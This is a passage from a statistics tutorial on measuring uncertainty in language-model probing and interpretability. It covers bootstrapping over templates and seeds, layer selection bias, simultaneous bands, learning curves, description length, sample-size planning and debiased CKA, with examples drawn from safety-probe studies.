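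She can avoid estimating ρ. For each of the 100 test templates, she averages the ten values of d, then divides the standard deviation of these 100 averages by 10, the square root of 100. Resampling whole templates, as in the first procedure, has the same effect and also works when templates have different numbers of sentences.

There can be far fewer independent units than this. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied harmful tool calls, in which a language model requests a harmful action from other software. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict such calls from the activations just before the response. To choose a layer, they scored the probes on 2,560 responses per model, from 16 scenarios in five languages with 32 seeds each. Grouping related scenarios gave 11 families. They resampled whole families 10,000 times, kept the probes' predictions fixed, and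 used the same responses at every layer.

If the within-family correlation were 0.3 and the families were equal in size, 2,560 responses would carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. The problem was more severe for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which gave only two unsafe responses, both in the same family. The probe's score averages its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, so it is undefined for any resample that omits that family. This happened in 3,491 of the 10,000 resamples, close to the expected share of (10/11)¹¹, or 35%. The remaining resamples all contain the same two unsafe responses. Bonás and colleagues warn that even a narrow interval from these resamples is limited evidence about the chosen layer. They also note that drawing 10,000 resamples reduces the random error in calculating the interval but adds no new scenarios.

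### Combining the sources of variation

To cover all three sources at once, the analyst can draw training templates, test templates and a seed in every repetition, refit the probes, and score them on the resampled test set. If she has already run the three procedures separately, she can add the variances instead:

$$s_{\text{total}}^2\approx s_{\text{test}}^2+s_{\text{train}}^2+s_{\text{seed}}^2$$

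In an invented example, layer 9's accuracy has standard deviations of 0.023 from the test templates, 0.015 from the training templates and 0.001 from the seed. Adding the variances gives a total standard deviation of 0.027, with the seed contributing about 0.1% of the variance. The sum is approximate because it leaves out interactions, such as a training set that helps on only some of the test templates. If the training refits also changed the seed, their variance already includes the seed's, and adding it again would count it twice. The same calculation for comparing two layers uses the variances of the difference between their accuracies.

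Which variance terms to add up depends on the claim. An engineer who will deploy one particular probe needs only the variance from the test sample. To claim that layer 9 represents tense better than layer 7, an analyst must also include the variance from the training sample. If the claim is about BERT in general, the analyst also needs several separately pretrained copies of BERT.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 copies of BERT base that differ in starting weights and in the order of the training data. Each took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialised chips, so most probing studies couldn't produce their own. They also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, which separately resamples pretraining seeds and test items with replacement, then averages the score over both. Two layers of the same copy are naturally paired, so the analyst should keep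 them together in each resample. When two sets of models have no such pairing, Sellam and colleagues assume that the errors of the two averages are uncorrelated. This is conservative unless the true correlation is negative, which they consider unlikely. The method covers pretraining seeds, fine-tuning seeds and test items, so someone studying probes would have to add resampling of training templates.

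Three seeds are common, but that is very few for a bootstrap. For example, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 language models with three seeds for each setting and a fixed test set of 36,000 examples. Three seeds allow only ten distinct resamples, and one resample in nine contains the same seed three times. The bootstrap also underestimates the variance of the mean across seeds by a third on average. With so few seeds, it's clearer to plot the individual results.

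When items are grouped in two ways, as recordings can be by speaker and by word, both groupings need to be resampled. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) gives an example using language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its 6,000 answers cover 20 secret words, and every word uses the same set of prompts, which are of two kinds. One analysis resamples the words and keeps all 300 answers for each. Another resamples the words and both kinds of prompt at the same time, and keeps every combination of the items drawn. For each comparison between methods, the paper reports the share of 1,000 resamples in which it comes out the same way. This is often more useful than an interval for each method, because it compares the methods on the same resampled data.

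### Resampling before splitting

In all of these procedures the analyst splits the data first and resamples afterwards. The reverse order leaks. Suppose she draws 2,000 sentences with replacement from her 2,000, then puts a random 80% of the draws into training and 20% into the test set. For any test sentence, the chance that none of the 1,600 training draws picked the same sentence is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{1600}\approx e^{-0.8}\approx 0.45$$

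About 55% of the test sentences have an exact copy in the training set. If the true accuracy is 82% and the probe gets every memorised sentence right, the measured accuracy will be 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.82, or about 92%. Resampling whole templates doesn't help if the researcher counts copies of the same template as different templates, because 55% of the test templates will still have a copy in the training set.

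The simplest fix is to split by template first and then resample within each part. If she then splits the resampled training part again to get a validation set for choosing the regularisation, copies can still leak across that second split, so it must also keep all copies of a template on one side.

The alternative is to draw 200 templates with replacement from the original 200, train on the draw, and test on the templates left out, about 73 on average. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* uses this approach, which makes better use of a small dataset because every template is used for testing over repeated draws. But the probe trains on only about 127 distinct templates, so the average score usually understates the accuracy of a probe trained on all 200. The spread of the scores measures the total variation from training and test sampling, but doesn't separate the two.

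### Subsampling

In subsampling, the analyst draws a smaller number of templates without replacement, so no template is duplicated. This helps with any statistic that duplicates would distort, including many similarity scores. However, the raw spread across subsamples has the wrong size, so she has to rescale it.

Suppose she draws b of her n test templates and the scores of the subsamples have standard deviation s_b. For an average, the standard error at the full size n is

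$$\mathrm{SE}=s_b\,\sqrt{\frac{b}{n-b}}$$

The formula corrects for two opposing effects. A subsample of b templates varies more than the full sample of n, but subsamples drawn from the same n templates overlap, which makes them vary less. When b is half of n, the effects cancel and the raw spread needs no correction. With 80 of 100 templates, the raw spread is only half the standard error, so plotting it as an error bar makes the curve look twice as precise as it is. With 20 of 100, the raw spread is twice the standard error.

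The rescaling assumes that errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which is reasonable for test accuracy with fixed probes. The assumption is less reliable for training templates, because a probe trained on 50 templates is usually both less accurate and more variable than one trained on 100, and no single factor corrects for both. The refitting bootstrap is usually easier for training variation.

Subsampling does have a theoretical advantage for some statistics, such as the highest accuracy among several layers that are exactly tied in the population. The ordinary bootstrap gets the distribution of this maximum wrong even with unlimited data, whereas subsampling gets it right if the subsample size b grows while b/n shrinks to zero. With 100 templates, however, a small share of n leaves very little data in each subsample.

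### The best layer is an estimate

Papers often name the layer where a probing curve peaks. To see how certain this is, the analyst can record where the curve peaks in each resample. Suppose the peak is at layer 9 in 46% of resamples, layer 8 in 24%, layer 10 in 17%, layer 7 in 9%, and other layers in the remaining 4% (invented numbers). A fair summary is that the peak lies between layers 7 and 10. If the range should also reflect the choice of training data, she has to refit the probes in each resample.

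These shares are not the probabilities that each layer is best. If two layers are exactly equal in the population and the sample is large, the share of resamples in which one beats the other is about equally likely to take any value between 0% and 100%. In the comparison above, layer 9 beats layer 7 in about 88% of resamples when the correlation between differences is 0.3, but two equal layers would produce a split at least as lopsided about a quarter of the time.

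The peak accuracy is also biased upwards, by about 0.033 in the earlier example of 12 equally good layers (true accuracy 0.80, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02). One correction uses the bootstrap to estimate this bias. In each resample, the analyst finds the most accurate layer and subtracts its accuracy on the original test set from its accuracy in the resample. She then averages these differences and subtracts the average from the reported peak.

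This correction removes too little. In a resample, each layer's error is its original error plus a new one of about the same size. The winning layer has the largest sum, which averages 1.63 × √2 × 0.02 = 0.046, where 1.63 is the expected maximum of 12 standard normal draws. On average, only half of this is new error, so the correction is 0.023 when the true excess is 0.033. Percentiles of the resampled peaks are even worse. They centre on about 0.846 because resampling further inflates scores that are already inflated.

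Choosing the layer on separate validation templates, as before, avoids the inflation. The analyst can also avoid it without setting templates aside. She chooses the best layer on each resample of the test templates, scores that layer on the 37 or so templates the resample left out, and averages the scores. In the example this gives 0.80 on average. If the layers really differ, the result will be slightly low, because she chooses each time with fewer distinct templates than she has.

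*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) uses folds for the same purpose. It probes 12 layers per model and divides the words into three groups. For each test group, it uses the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. Peak accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than accuracy at the layers chosen this way, depending on the task, so choosing the layer on test data would have inflated accuracy only slightly in this study.

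In their EEG experiments, Jeon and colleagues compared the highest test score over all layers with the test score of the layer that did best on validation data. The difference averaged 0.034 over 36 combinations of model and dataset, and reached 0.191 in one of them. In 9 of the 36, changing the selection rule reversed the comparison between the best layer and the final layer. A layer picked by its test score can never score below the final layer on that test set, so a finding that an earlier layer is at least as good is guaranteed in advance. The average difference includes both inflation from selecting on test data and accuracy lost when selecting on validation data picked a worse layer.

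This problem affects fitted directions as well as layers. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measures how well a direction in a model's activations separates the two prompts in each of 16 contrasting pairs. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on harmful content, the separation was 8.37 standard deviations, but the bootstrap interval was 3.64 to 7.95, entirely below that estimate. The paper attributes this to choosing the direction that best separates those same 16 pairs. An estimate outside its own interval is suspect, and testing the direction on new pairs would be a better remedy than computing another interval.

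### Bands for the shape of the curve

A claim such as "accuracy rises to layer 9 and then falls" concerns many layers at once. If each layer's interval has a 95% chance of covering that layer's true value, the chance that all the intervals do so can be much lower. With 12 independent layers, it would be 0.95¹², or 54%. It is higher when layers share test items, but usually still below 95%. Bonás and colleagues note that their layer-wise intervals have this limit and don't adjust for picking the best layer.

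A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. The analyst can build one from the resamples she already has.

1. For each layer, compute the standard deviation of its resampled accuracies.
2. In each resample, divide every layer's deviation from its original accuracy by that standard deviation, and keep the largest absolute value over the 12 layers.
3. Find the 95th percentile of these largest values and call it c.
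4. Draw the band at c standard deviations above and below the curve.

For a single layer, c would be 1.96, and for 12 independent layers, about 2.86. Real layers are correlated, so c falls in between. Using the same resample for every layer is essential because c depends on how strongly the layers are correlated.

A band around the accuracies is often wider than a claim about the curve's shape requires. A resample with many hard templates lowers all 12 accuracies together, which widens the band but doesn't change the shape. Subtracting each resampled curve's average over layers before computing the band removes this shared movement. If a flat line at zero then fits inside the band, the data are compatible with a flat curve.

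To make claims about a peak, she should apply the four steps to the differences between layers. She should include all 66 pairs because she found layer 9 by looking at the curve. If she had named it before seeing the results, the 11 differences between it and the other layers would be enough. She can say that layer 9 is the peak only if the intervals for its leads over all the other layers are above zero. Otherwise, she can list the layers that could still be the peak. Layer 7 would be on that list, since the interval for its gap to layer 9 included zero even before adjusting for the other comparisons.

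### Error bars for the best of 100 seeds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has a similar problem with a maximum, but over seeds. The team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Many of the probes were non-linear, so their results depended on the seed. For each design, the team trained probes with 100 seeds, chose the one with the lowest validation loss, and reported its test loss.

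An ordinary bootstrap over the seeds works badly here. The best seed appears in 63% of resamples and is selected whenever it appears, so most resamples give exactly the same test loss. The top three seeds together account for 95% of the results. Kramár and colleagues therefore smoothed the data before resampling.

1. Record the validation loss and the test loss t of each seed, and exclude failed runs.
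2. Convert each test loss to log(t/(1 − t)), so that smoothing can't push it below 0 or above 1.
3. Fit a smooth two-dimensional density to the pairs of losses. This places a small bell-shaped hill on every pair and adds the hills together.
4. Draw as many artificial pairs as there were seeds, choose the one with the lowest validation loss, and convert its test loss back to the original scale.
5. Repeat 20,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

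The interval estimates how much the reported test loss would vary if someone trained another 100 seeds and picked the best again. A standard formula sets the width of the hills, which partly affects how wide the interval is.

The interval doesn't include variation from the choice of test prompts, which is a serious omission for one of the test sets. The published error rates for harmless multi-turn conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, so that test set probably contains 61 conversations. The probe chosen for further study wrongly flagged 11.48% of them, or 7 of 61. If the conversations are independent, that rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, and training with more seeds can't reduce it.

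Kramár and colleagues also compared the probes with language models, which gave one fixed answer per prompt. The language models' error bars therefore cover only the uncertainty from the finite test set, which the probes' error bars leave out. Both appear in the same plot, but readers can't compare a probe with a language model by checking whether their bars overlap. A paired bootstrap over the shared test prompts, with the seed selection repeated in each resample, would make the two comparable.

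The comparisons between probe designs are easier to interpret. The selected design beat both linear baselines in every bootstrap comparison, but it beat a design found by automated search only 51% of the time. On this fixed test set, the advantage over the linear baselines therefore doesn't depend on lucky seeds, but the variation across seeds doesn't show which of the two leading designs is better.

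The smoothing method doesn't work for the choice of layer. An artificial seed between two real ones makes sense because seeds are interchangeable draws from one distribution, but layers are fixed parts of the network, so an artificial layer between layers 7 and 9 wouldn't make sense. To measure uncertainty about which layer is best, the analyst has to resample templates instead.

### When the result is a set of components

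Some analyses, such as circuit discovery, select many parts of a network rather than a single best layer. A circuit is a small set of connections that researchers think produces some behaviour. To find one, they typically score every connection by how much the network's output changes when they alter the signal passing through it. They then average the scores over a dataset and keep the connections that pass a selection rule.

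Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, bootstrapped the whole procedure of finding a circuit. They drew 100 resampled datasets, found a circuit on each, and measured the overlap of every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The mean over three language models and three tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. A published circuit from a single dataset could therefore have looked quite different with another sample.

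The scores of individual connections vary a lot between inputs. On GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact scores was often about half their mean, and with a common fast approximation it often exceeded the mean. Averaging reduces this noise, but a small change in the averages can still determine whether a connection is selected. Similarly, a small change in the accuracies of two layers can change which layer of a probing curve is best.

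The overlap was much higher when Méloux and colleagues used newly generated datasets (0.790) or paraphrased prompts (0.799) than when they used bootstrap resamples (0.561). They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the exact list of connections. Sampling error doesn't readily explain the gap between resamples and new datasets because, for an average, two bootstrap resamples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size from the same population. The new datasets may have differed in size, or the duplicates in a resample may have affected the selection step. Until someone separates these explanations, 0.561 is more useful as evidence that circuits are sensitive to the dataset than as an estimate of how much a circuit would change on new data.

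They tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. A fixed threshold penalizes small circuits. Some circuits in their tests had only six connections, and swapping just one lowers the Jaccard index to 5/7, or 0.71. Reporting how often each connection appears across the resamples would be more informative, because it would show whether the circuit has a stable core.

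## How many labelled examples a probing comparison needs

With 100 test templates, the analyst probing for tense couldn't tell whether layer 9 is better than layer 7. If she writes and labels more, she has to decide whether to test or train on them. Adding them to the training set changes the probes, so the difference between the layers can grow, shrink or change sign.

### Drawing a learning curve

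Probes usually improve with more training data, so a probe's accuracy describes a layer only at one training-set size. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) define a probe's loss at size n as the loss it reaches on the whole population after training on n items, averaged over all training sets of that size. The loss on one item is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. On a two-way task, it is 1 bit for a probe that gives each label 50%, and close to 0 for one that is confident and right. A plot of the average loss against n is a learning curve.

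To estimate one for each layer, the analyst can proceed as follows.

1. Keep the 100 test templates fixed.
2. Choose training sizes that roughly double, such as 6, 12, 25, 50 and 100 templates.
3. At each size below 100, draw 20 random subsets of the training templates without replacement. Use the same subsets for every layer.
4. Refit everything on each subset, including the choice of regularisation, because small training sets usually need more of it.
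5. Score each probe on the test templates, and plot the mean and spread at each size.

As with any subsampling, overlap between the subsets makes the spread too small at the larger training sizes. She can correct for this by dividing the spread at each size by √(1 − b/n), where b is the number of templates in each subset and n is the total number of templates. With 50 of 100 templates, this multiplies the spread by about 1.4. This correction is only a rough guide for refitted probes, and she still needs the refitting bootstrap to estimate the spread at the full size.

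### Two layers that swap places

Suppose the analyst moves 60 of the test templates into training, so she can train on up to 1,600 sentences, and compares layers 4 and 9. The losses in this table are invented and given in bits per label. The next part explains the last two columns, which are code lengths in bits.

| Training sentences | Loss, layer 4 | Loss, layer 9 | Code length, layer 4 | Code length, layer 9 |
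|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 170 | 190 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 298 | 342 |
| 800 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 538 | 590 |
| 1,600 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 1,002 | 990 |

An analyst with 400 training sentences would report that layer 4 represents tense better than layer 9, and one with 800 would report the reverse, though both would have measured correctly. This could happen if layer 4 carried a noisy version of tense in one strong direction, while layer 9 carried a cleaner version spread over many weak directions.

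Whitney and colleagues give an extreme example of a ranking that reverses as the training set grows. Each input is d random bits, and the label is whether some unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a single bit that matches the label, say, 90% of the time, so predictions from it are 90% accurate for any number of training examples. The other is the raw bits, which give predictions little better than chance with far fewer than d examples. Once the examples include d linearly independent inputs, solving a system of equations recovers the subset and predicts every label. With d + 10 examples, the chance of not having d linearly independent inputs is below 1 in 1,000. A linear probe can't represent this rule, so the reversal also depends on the kind of probe. Whitney and colleagues also report rank changes with dataset size on real data.

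They propose fixing the loss instead of the number of labels. The analyst chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task, then finds how many labelled examples each layer needs to reach it. In the table, layer 4 is the first to reach 0.60 bits, at 400 sentences. If the target is 0.55 bits, layer 9 reaches it before 800 sentences, and layer 4 doesn't reach it within 1,600. The ranking can therefore still change with the target, but a target loss is easier to justify than the number of labels that happened to be available.

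### Description length as a summary of the curve

With 12 layers, the analyst may want one number per curve. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, supplied one that researchers still use. Imagine a sender who has the representations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, using as few bits as possible. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block. The total, called the online or prequential code length, is

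$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here the blocks end at items t₁ to t_S, x and y are the representations and labels, and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ items. For layer 9 in the table, the first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode. The next 100 take 0.90 bits each, the next 200 take 0.76, the next 400 take 0.62 and the last 800 take 0.50, for a total of 990 bits. The code length is therefore approximately the area under the learning curve.

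Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with about 950,000 words, each labelled with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total. Layers 1 and 2 had almost the same accuracy, 97.5% and 97.3%, but code lengths of 96 and 115 kilobits. They also ran Hewitt and Liang's random-label test, which assigns one random tag to each distinct word. On layer 1, accuracy for the random tags was still 91.9%, but their code was more than five times as long as the code for the real tags. Code length reflects how many labels the probe needed to reach its final accuracy, which accuracy at the full training size does not show.

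The code length still depends on the size of the dataset. In the table, the probe on layer 9 has the lower loss at 800 training sentences, but its code is 52 bits longer because it includes the early losses. The code lengths change order by 1,600 sentences, well after the losses do. Whitney and colleagues note that the code length grows without limit as the dataset grows, unless the representation determines the label completely. They also warn that it can vary a lot with the order of the items when the dataset is small. Zhu and colleagues found that early blocks sometimes took more bits than they would with a uniform code.

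Averaging over several random orders helps. As with any other split, all examples from a template should go in the same block. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a variant that updates the probe after every ten items. With any variant, the analyst has already trained the probes that make up the learning curve, so she may as well publish the curve alongside the total.

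### Planning from a pilot study

Zhu and colleagues tried to calculate the required number of labels in advance. In a pilot study, the researcher compares two probing set-ups on a small dataset and records their accuracies, R₁ and R₂. If the two are nearly equal, there may be no difference to find. Otherwise the researcher calculates how many training items would bring each probe within |R₁ − R₂|/2 of the best classifier of its kind. If both probes are that close, the best classifiers should rank in the same order as the probes.

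To answer this, they use a generalisation bound, a guarantee from learning theory about how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best one. For a set F of possible classifiers and n training items, the shortfall is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. They set δ to 10⁻⁸. A linear probe on D features has D + 1 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number with 2³² possible values, and they count the classifiers as |F| = 2³² × (D + 1). For D = 4,096 and n = 65,536, the logarithm is 49.6 and the bound is 0.039, the figure they publish.

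The count is wrong. A four-digit PIN has 10⁴ possible values, not 10 × 4, and in the same way D + 1 weights have (2³²)^(D+1) possible settings. The logarithm then rises from 49.6 to about 90,900, and the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 90{,}900}{65{,}536}}\approx 1.67$$

This bound stays above 1 until n reaches about 182,000, and two accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is vacuous for smaller samples. A bound of 0.05 takes some 73 million training items, compared with the 40,000 they give.

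The published count also grows implausibly slowly with the number of features. Going from 768 to 4,096 features raises the required training data by only 3.5%, although a probe with five times as many weights can overfit far more easily.

Their count gives about 960,000 training sentences for the two-percentage-point lead in the tense example, and the correct count gives about 340 million. Sharper bounds exist, partly because many settings of the weights give the same classifier. But any guarantee that covers every possible population needs training data roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Regularised probes on real activations often do much better than this worst case, so a measured learning curve is probably a better guide to training set size.

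### What the simulated power results still support

Zhu and colleagues checked their recommendations with McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which two probes disagree. If only the second probe is right on n₀₁ items and only the first on n₁₀, the test computes

$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_{01}-n_{10})^2}{n_{01}+n_{10}}$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level when this exceeds 3.84. (Their paper writes the formula with proportions, but the threshold applies to counts.) In the tense example, only layer 9 is right on 50 sentences and only layer 7 on 30, so χ² is 400/80, or 5.0, which would be significant if the sentences were independent.

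The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. To estimate it, they repeatedly drew samples from the test results, ran McNemar's test on each and counted the share that came out significant. They wanted power of at least 0.8. By this standard, even 1,000 independent sentences would be too few for the tense analyst, because if the true rates were 5% and 3%, only about 61% of such test sets would give a significant result.

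These comparisons used tasks from SentEval, a collection of probing datasets, with four training items for every test item. GloVe here means the average of a sentence's GloVe word vectors. The recommendations vary because they come from pilots of different sizes.

| Comparison and task | Test items with enough power | Matching training items | Recommended training items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a corrupted BERT, detecting swapped words | 256 | 1,024 | 17,331 to 49,647 |
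| BERT and GloVe, tense | 4,096 | 16,384 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 |
| Linear probe and one with a hidden layer, sentence length | 3,072 | 12,288 | 40,001 to 148,437 |
| Linear probe and one with a hidden layer, detecting swapped words | More than 16,384 | More than 65,536 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 |

The simulations don't use the bound, so the counting error doesn't affect them. They are useful evidence about how many test items particular comparisons need. Detecting a gap of about 13 points between BERT and its corrupted copy took 256 test items, while detecting a gap of about 3 points between BERT and GloVe took more than 1,024.

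The simulations don't validate the recommendations, though. Zhu and colleagues count a recommendation as successful if it gives sufficient power, so any very large number would pass. For BERT and GloVe, the recommendations were 10 to 280 times a training size that was already sufficient. Training and test sets also grew together, so the results can't separate the benefit of better probes from that of a larger test set.

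Small pilots also make the recommendation unreliable, because it depends on the square of the observed difference. The BERT and GloVe pilots gave gaps between 0.009 and 0.049, so their recommendations differ by a factor of 29. The pilots also averaged the absolute difference over runs, and this average is above zero even for equally good probes. If two such probes disagreed on 8% of items, the average with 64 test items would be about 0.028, compared with 0.034 in the smallest BERT and GloVe pilot.

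For the last row of the table, they conclude that there is no difference. But the average gap with 16,384 test items was 1.3 points. If the probes disagreed on 20% of items or fewer, a gap of that size in every training run would be at least 3.7 standard errors, and the test would nearly always detect it. So the gap probably varied between runs, in which case more test items wouldn't have helped.

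### Safety probes with up to a million labels

Wu and Wei (October 2026) measured learning curves over a much wider range. They built six datasets for training probes that monitor language models, covering tasks such as recognising false statements and harmful requests. Each dataset consists of pairs of texts that are identical except for the words that determine the label. They trained two kinds of probe on each of 20 models, using ten training-set sizes, from 32 to a million labels. They used three seeds, each with different training items.

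They report error as E = 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. For a probe that reads every layer at every token, they fitted

$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt{N}},\qquad E(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where D is the number of labels and N is the model's size in billions of parameters. E(N) is the error that remains with unlimited labels. The error has fallen halfway from 0.5 to E(N) when D = B/√N, so larger models need fewer labels. For true and false statements on the Qwen2.5 family, α is 0.216, with a 90% interval of 0.205 to 0.225, and B is 3,427, with an interval of 3,053 to 3,879.

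Those intervals come from resampling the three seeds, so they don't account for the choice of test items or for error in the shape of the curve. The error from the curve's shape is large. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the formula puts the halfway point at about 600 labels, but a separate fit to that model gives 1,356. The interval is narrowest for harmful requests, where B is 112, with a range of 111 to 113. Yet the formula is off by 0.122 on one measurement there. Letting the steepness of the curve vary lowers B to 53 and cuts the typical error from 0.040 to 0.012. For planning a dataset, B is accurate to within a factor of two or three at best.

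The number of labels needed also depends on the task. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same kind of probe reached an error of 0.10 with about 920 labels for harmful requests, 3,000 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 220,000 for policy violations. For true and false statements, it did not reach that error with a million labels.

Rankings also changed with the number of labels. A simpler probe, which reads only the last token at one layer, did better with few labels, but the all-layer probe overtook it at about 9,100 labels on the 32-billion-parameter model. Wu and Wei had predicted 9,300 from smaller models alone, so the formula can help in choosing between probes even though its individual constants are uncertain.

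They found the same kind of swap within a single layer, between a probe that read only the last token and one that learned how much weight to give each of the last 64 positions. The leads in this table are differences in E.

| Model | Last token's lead at 100 labels | Learned weights lead from | Learned weights' lead at 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.028 | 3,162 labels | 0.046 |
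| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.057 | 1,000 labels | 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.065 | 316 labels | 0.025 |

A researcher would conclude that the last token is the best place to read whether a statement is true if they had 100 labels, but that combining positions is better if they had 10,000. On the largest of these models, the learned weights' lead then shrank to 0.008 at a million labels.

The million labels come from statements about only 37 relations, such as birthplace, so they are not all independent. Wu and Wei hold out data by relation. Changing the random seed draws different statements about the same relations, so the curves show how a probe improves with more labels of the same kind. Labels from new relations might improve it faster.

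### How many test templates layers 7 and 9 need

For the size of the test set, the analyst can use a standard calculation. Let ψ be the share of sentences on which exactly one of the two layers is right, and δ the difference between their accuracies. In her data, ψ = 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 and δ = 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. For a power of 0.8 at the 5% level, McNemar's test needs about

$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

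independent sentences. With ten sentences per template and the design effect of 3.7 from before, that becomes about 5,800 sentences from 580 templates. Her 100 test templates give a power of only about 21%.

Writing more sentences per template takes less work than writing new templates, but it helps much less. With m sentences per template and the same within-template correlation of 0.3, she needs about 1,570 × (0.3 + 0.7/m) templates. That is 690 templates for m = 5 and 580 for m = 10, and the number never falls below 470, however large m is.

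The size of the lead affects the required sample size most. If the layers still disagreed on 8% of sentences, she would need about 145 templates of ten sentences to detect a four-point lead, and about 2,300 to detect a one-point lead. Planning around the observed two-point lead is risky because she noticed layer 9 when it came out ahead, so its true lead is probably smaller. It is safer to plan for the smallest lead that would matter to her claim.

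This calculation treats the two probes as fixed. Suppose that retraining both on new templates made layer 9's lead vary with a standard deviation of one point. Even with unlimited test templates, a true lead of two points would then be only two standard errors, and her power to show that the layer itself is better couldn't exceed about 52%. She would need a larger training set or several separate ones. Averaging the lead over four training sets of the same size would halve that standard deviation.

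## Correcting similarity scores for the size of the sample

While a probe trained on too few sentences usually scores too low, CKA computed on too few usually comes out too high, even though it involves no fitting. The excess depends on the number of inputs and on the layers, so it can make one pair of layers look more alike than another even when neither pair has anything in common.

### Why unrelated layers get a positive CKA

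Suppose the analyst compares a layer of her encoder with a layer of some other network, on n independent sentences. Let K and L be the centred tables of dot products between sentences for the first and second layers. In terms of these tables, CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Suppose also that the layers are unrelated and each has d neurons that vary independently with variance 1. The dot product of two different sentences is as likely to be negative as positive, and its variance is d. But the dot product of a sentence with itself is its squared length, which is about d in both layers.

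In the numerator, the products for different sentences average zero, while the n self-pairs contribute about d² each. In the denominator, each layer's squared entries add up to about nd² from the self-pairs and n²d from the rest. So the expected score is about

$$\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 768 neurons, this is 0.43 for 1,000 sentences and 0.07 for 10,000, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 76,000. Every sentence resembles itself in any representation, and the plug-in score (the ordinary formula applied to the sample) includes this self-similarity as agreement between the layers. The score of exactly 1 on two inputs was an extreme case of this effect.

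Layers that really are related get inflated scores too. If their true CKA is ρ, the plug-in score averages about

$$\frac{\rho+d/n}{1+d/n}$$

A true value of 0.30 would come out as 0.60 with 1,000 sentences and 0.35 with 10,000.

Width matters as much as sample size. Two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons score about 0.80 on 1,000 sentences. Larger models can therefore appear more alike just because they are wider, an effect that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calls the width confounder.

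Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance score. What counts is the participation ratio

$$\gamma=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the λs are the variances along the layer's principal components. It equals d if all directions vary equally, and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. If both layers have the same γ, the chance score is about γ/(n + γ). For 1,000 sentences that is 0.05 when γ is 50 and 0.23 when γ is 300. A layer-wise CKA curve between two unrelated networks could therefore have a clear peak at the layers whose activations spread over the most directions.

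RSA doesn't have this problem if the analyst leaves the diagonal of the distance tables out of the correlation. The correlation then averages exactly zero over all ways of shuffling the inputs.

### Dropping the self-pairs

The standard correction comes from Song and colleagues, who published it in 2012 for a different purpose, feature selection. It estimates the numerator of CKA from pairs of different inputs only. Let r_i be the sum of row i of K without its diagonal entry, and s_i the same for L. The estimator is

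$$\hat H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\Big[\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i r_i s_i+\frac{\sum_i r_i\,\sum_i s_i}{(n-1)(n-2)}\Big]$$

The last two terms take the place of ordinary centring. Centring would let the self-pairs back in, since every sentence contributes to the mean that the analyst subtracts from it. (Subtracting the means beforehand does no harm, because the terms cancel any constant shift.) Debiased CKA uses this estimate three times:

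$$\mathrm{CKA}_{S}=\frac{\hat H(K,L)}{\sqrt{\hat H(K,K)\,\hat H(L,L)}}$$

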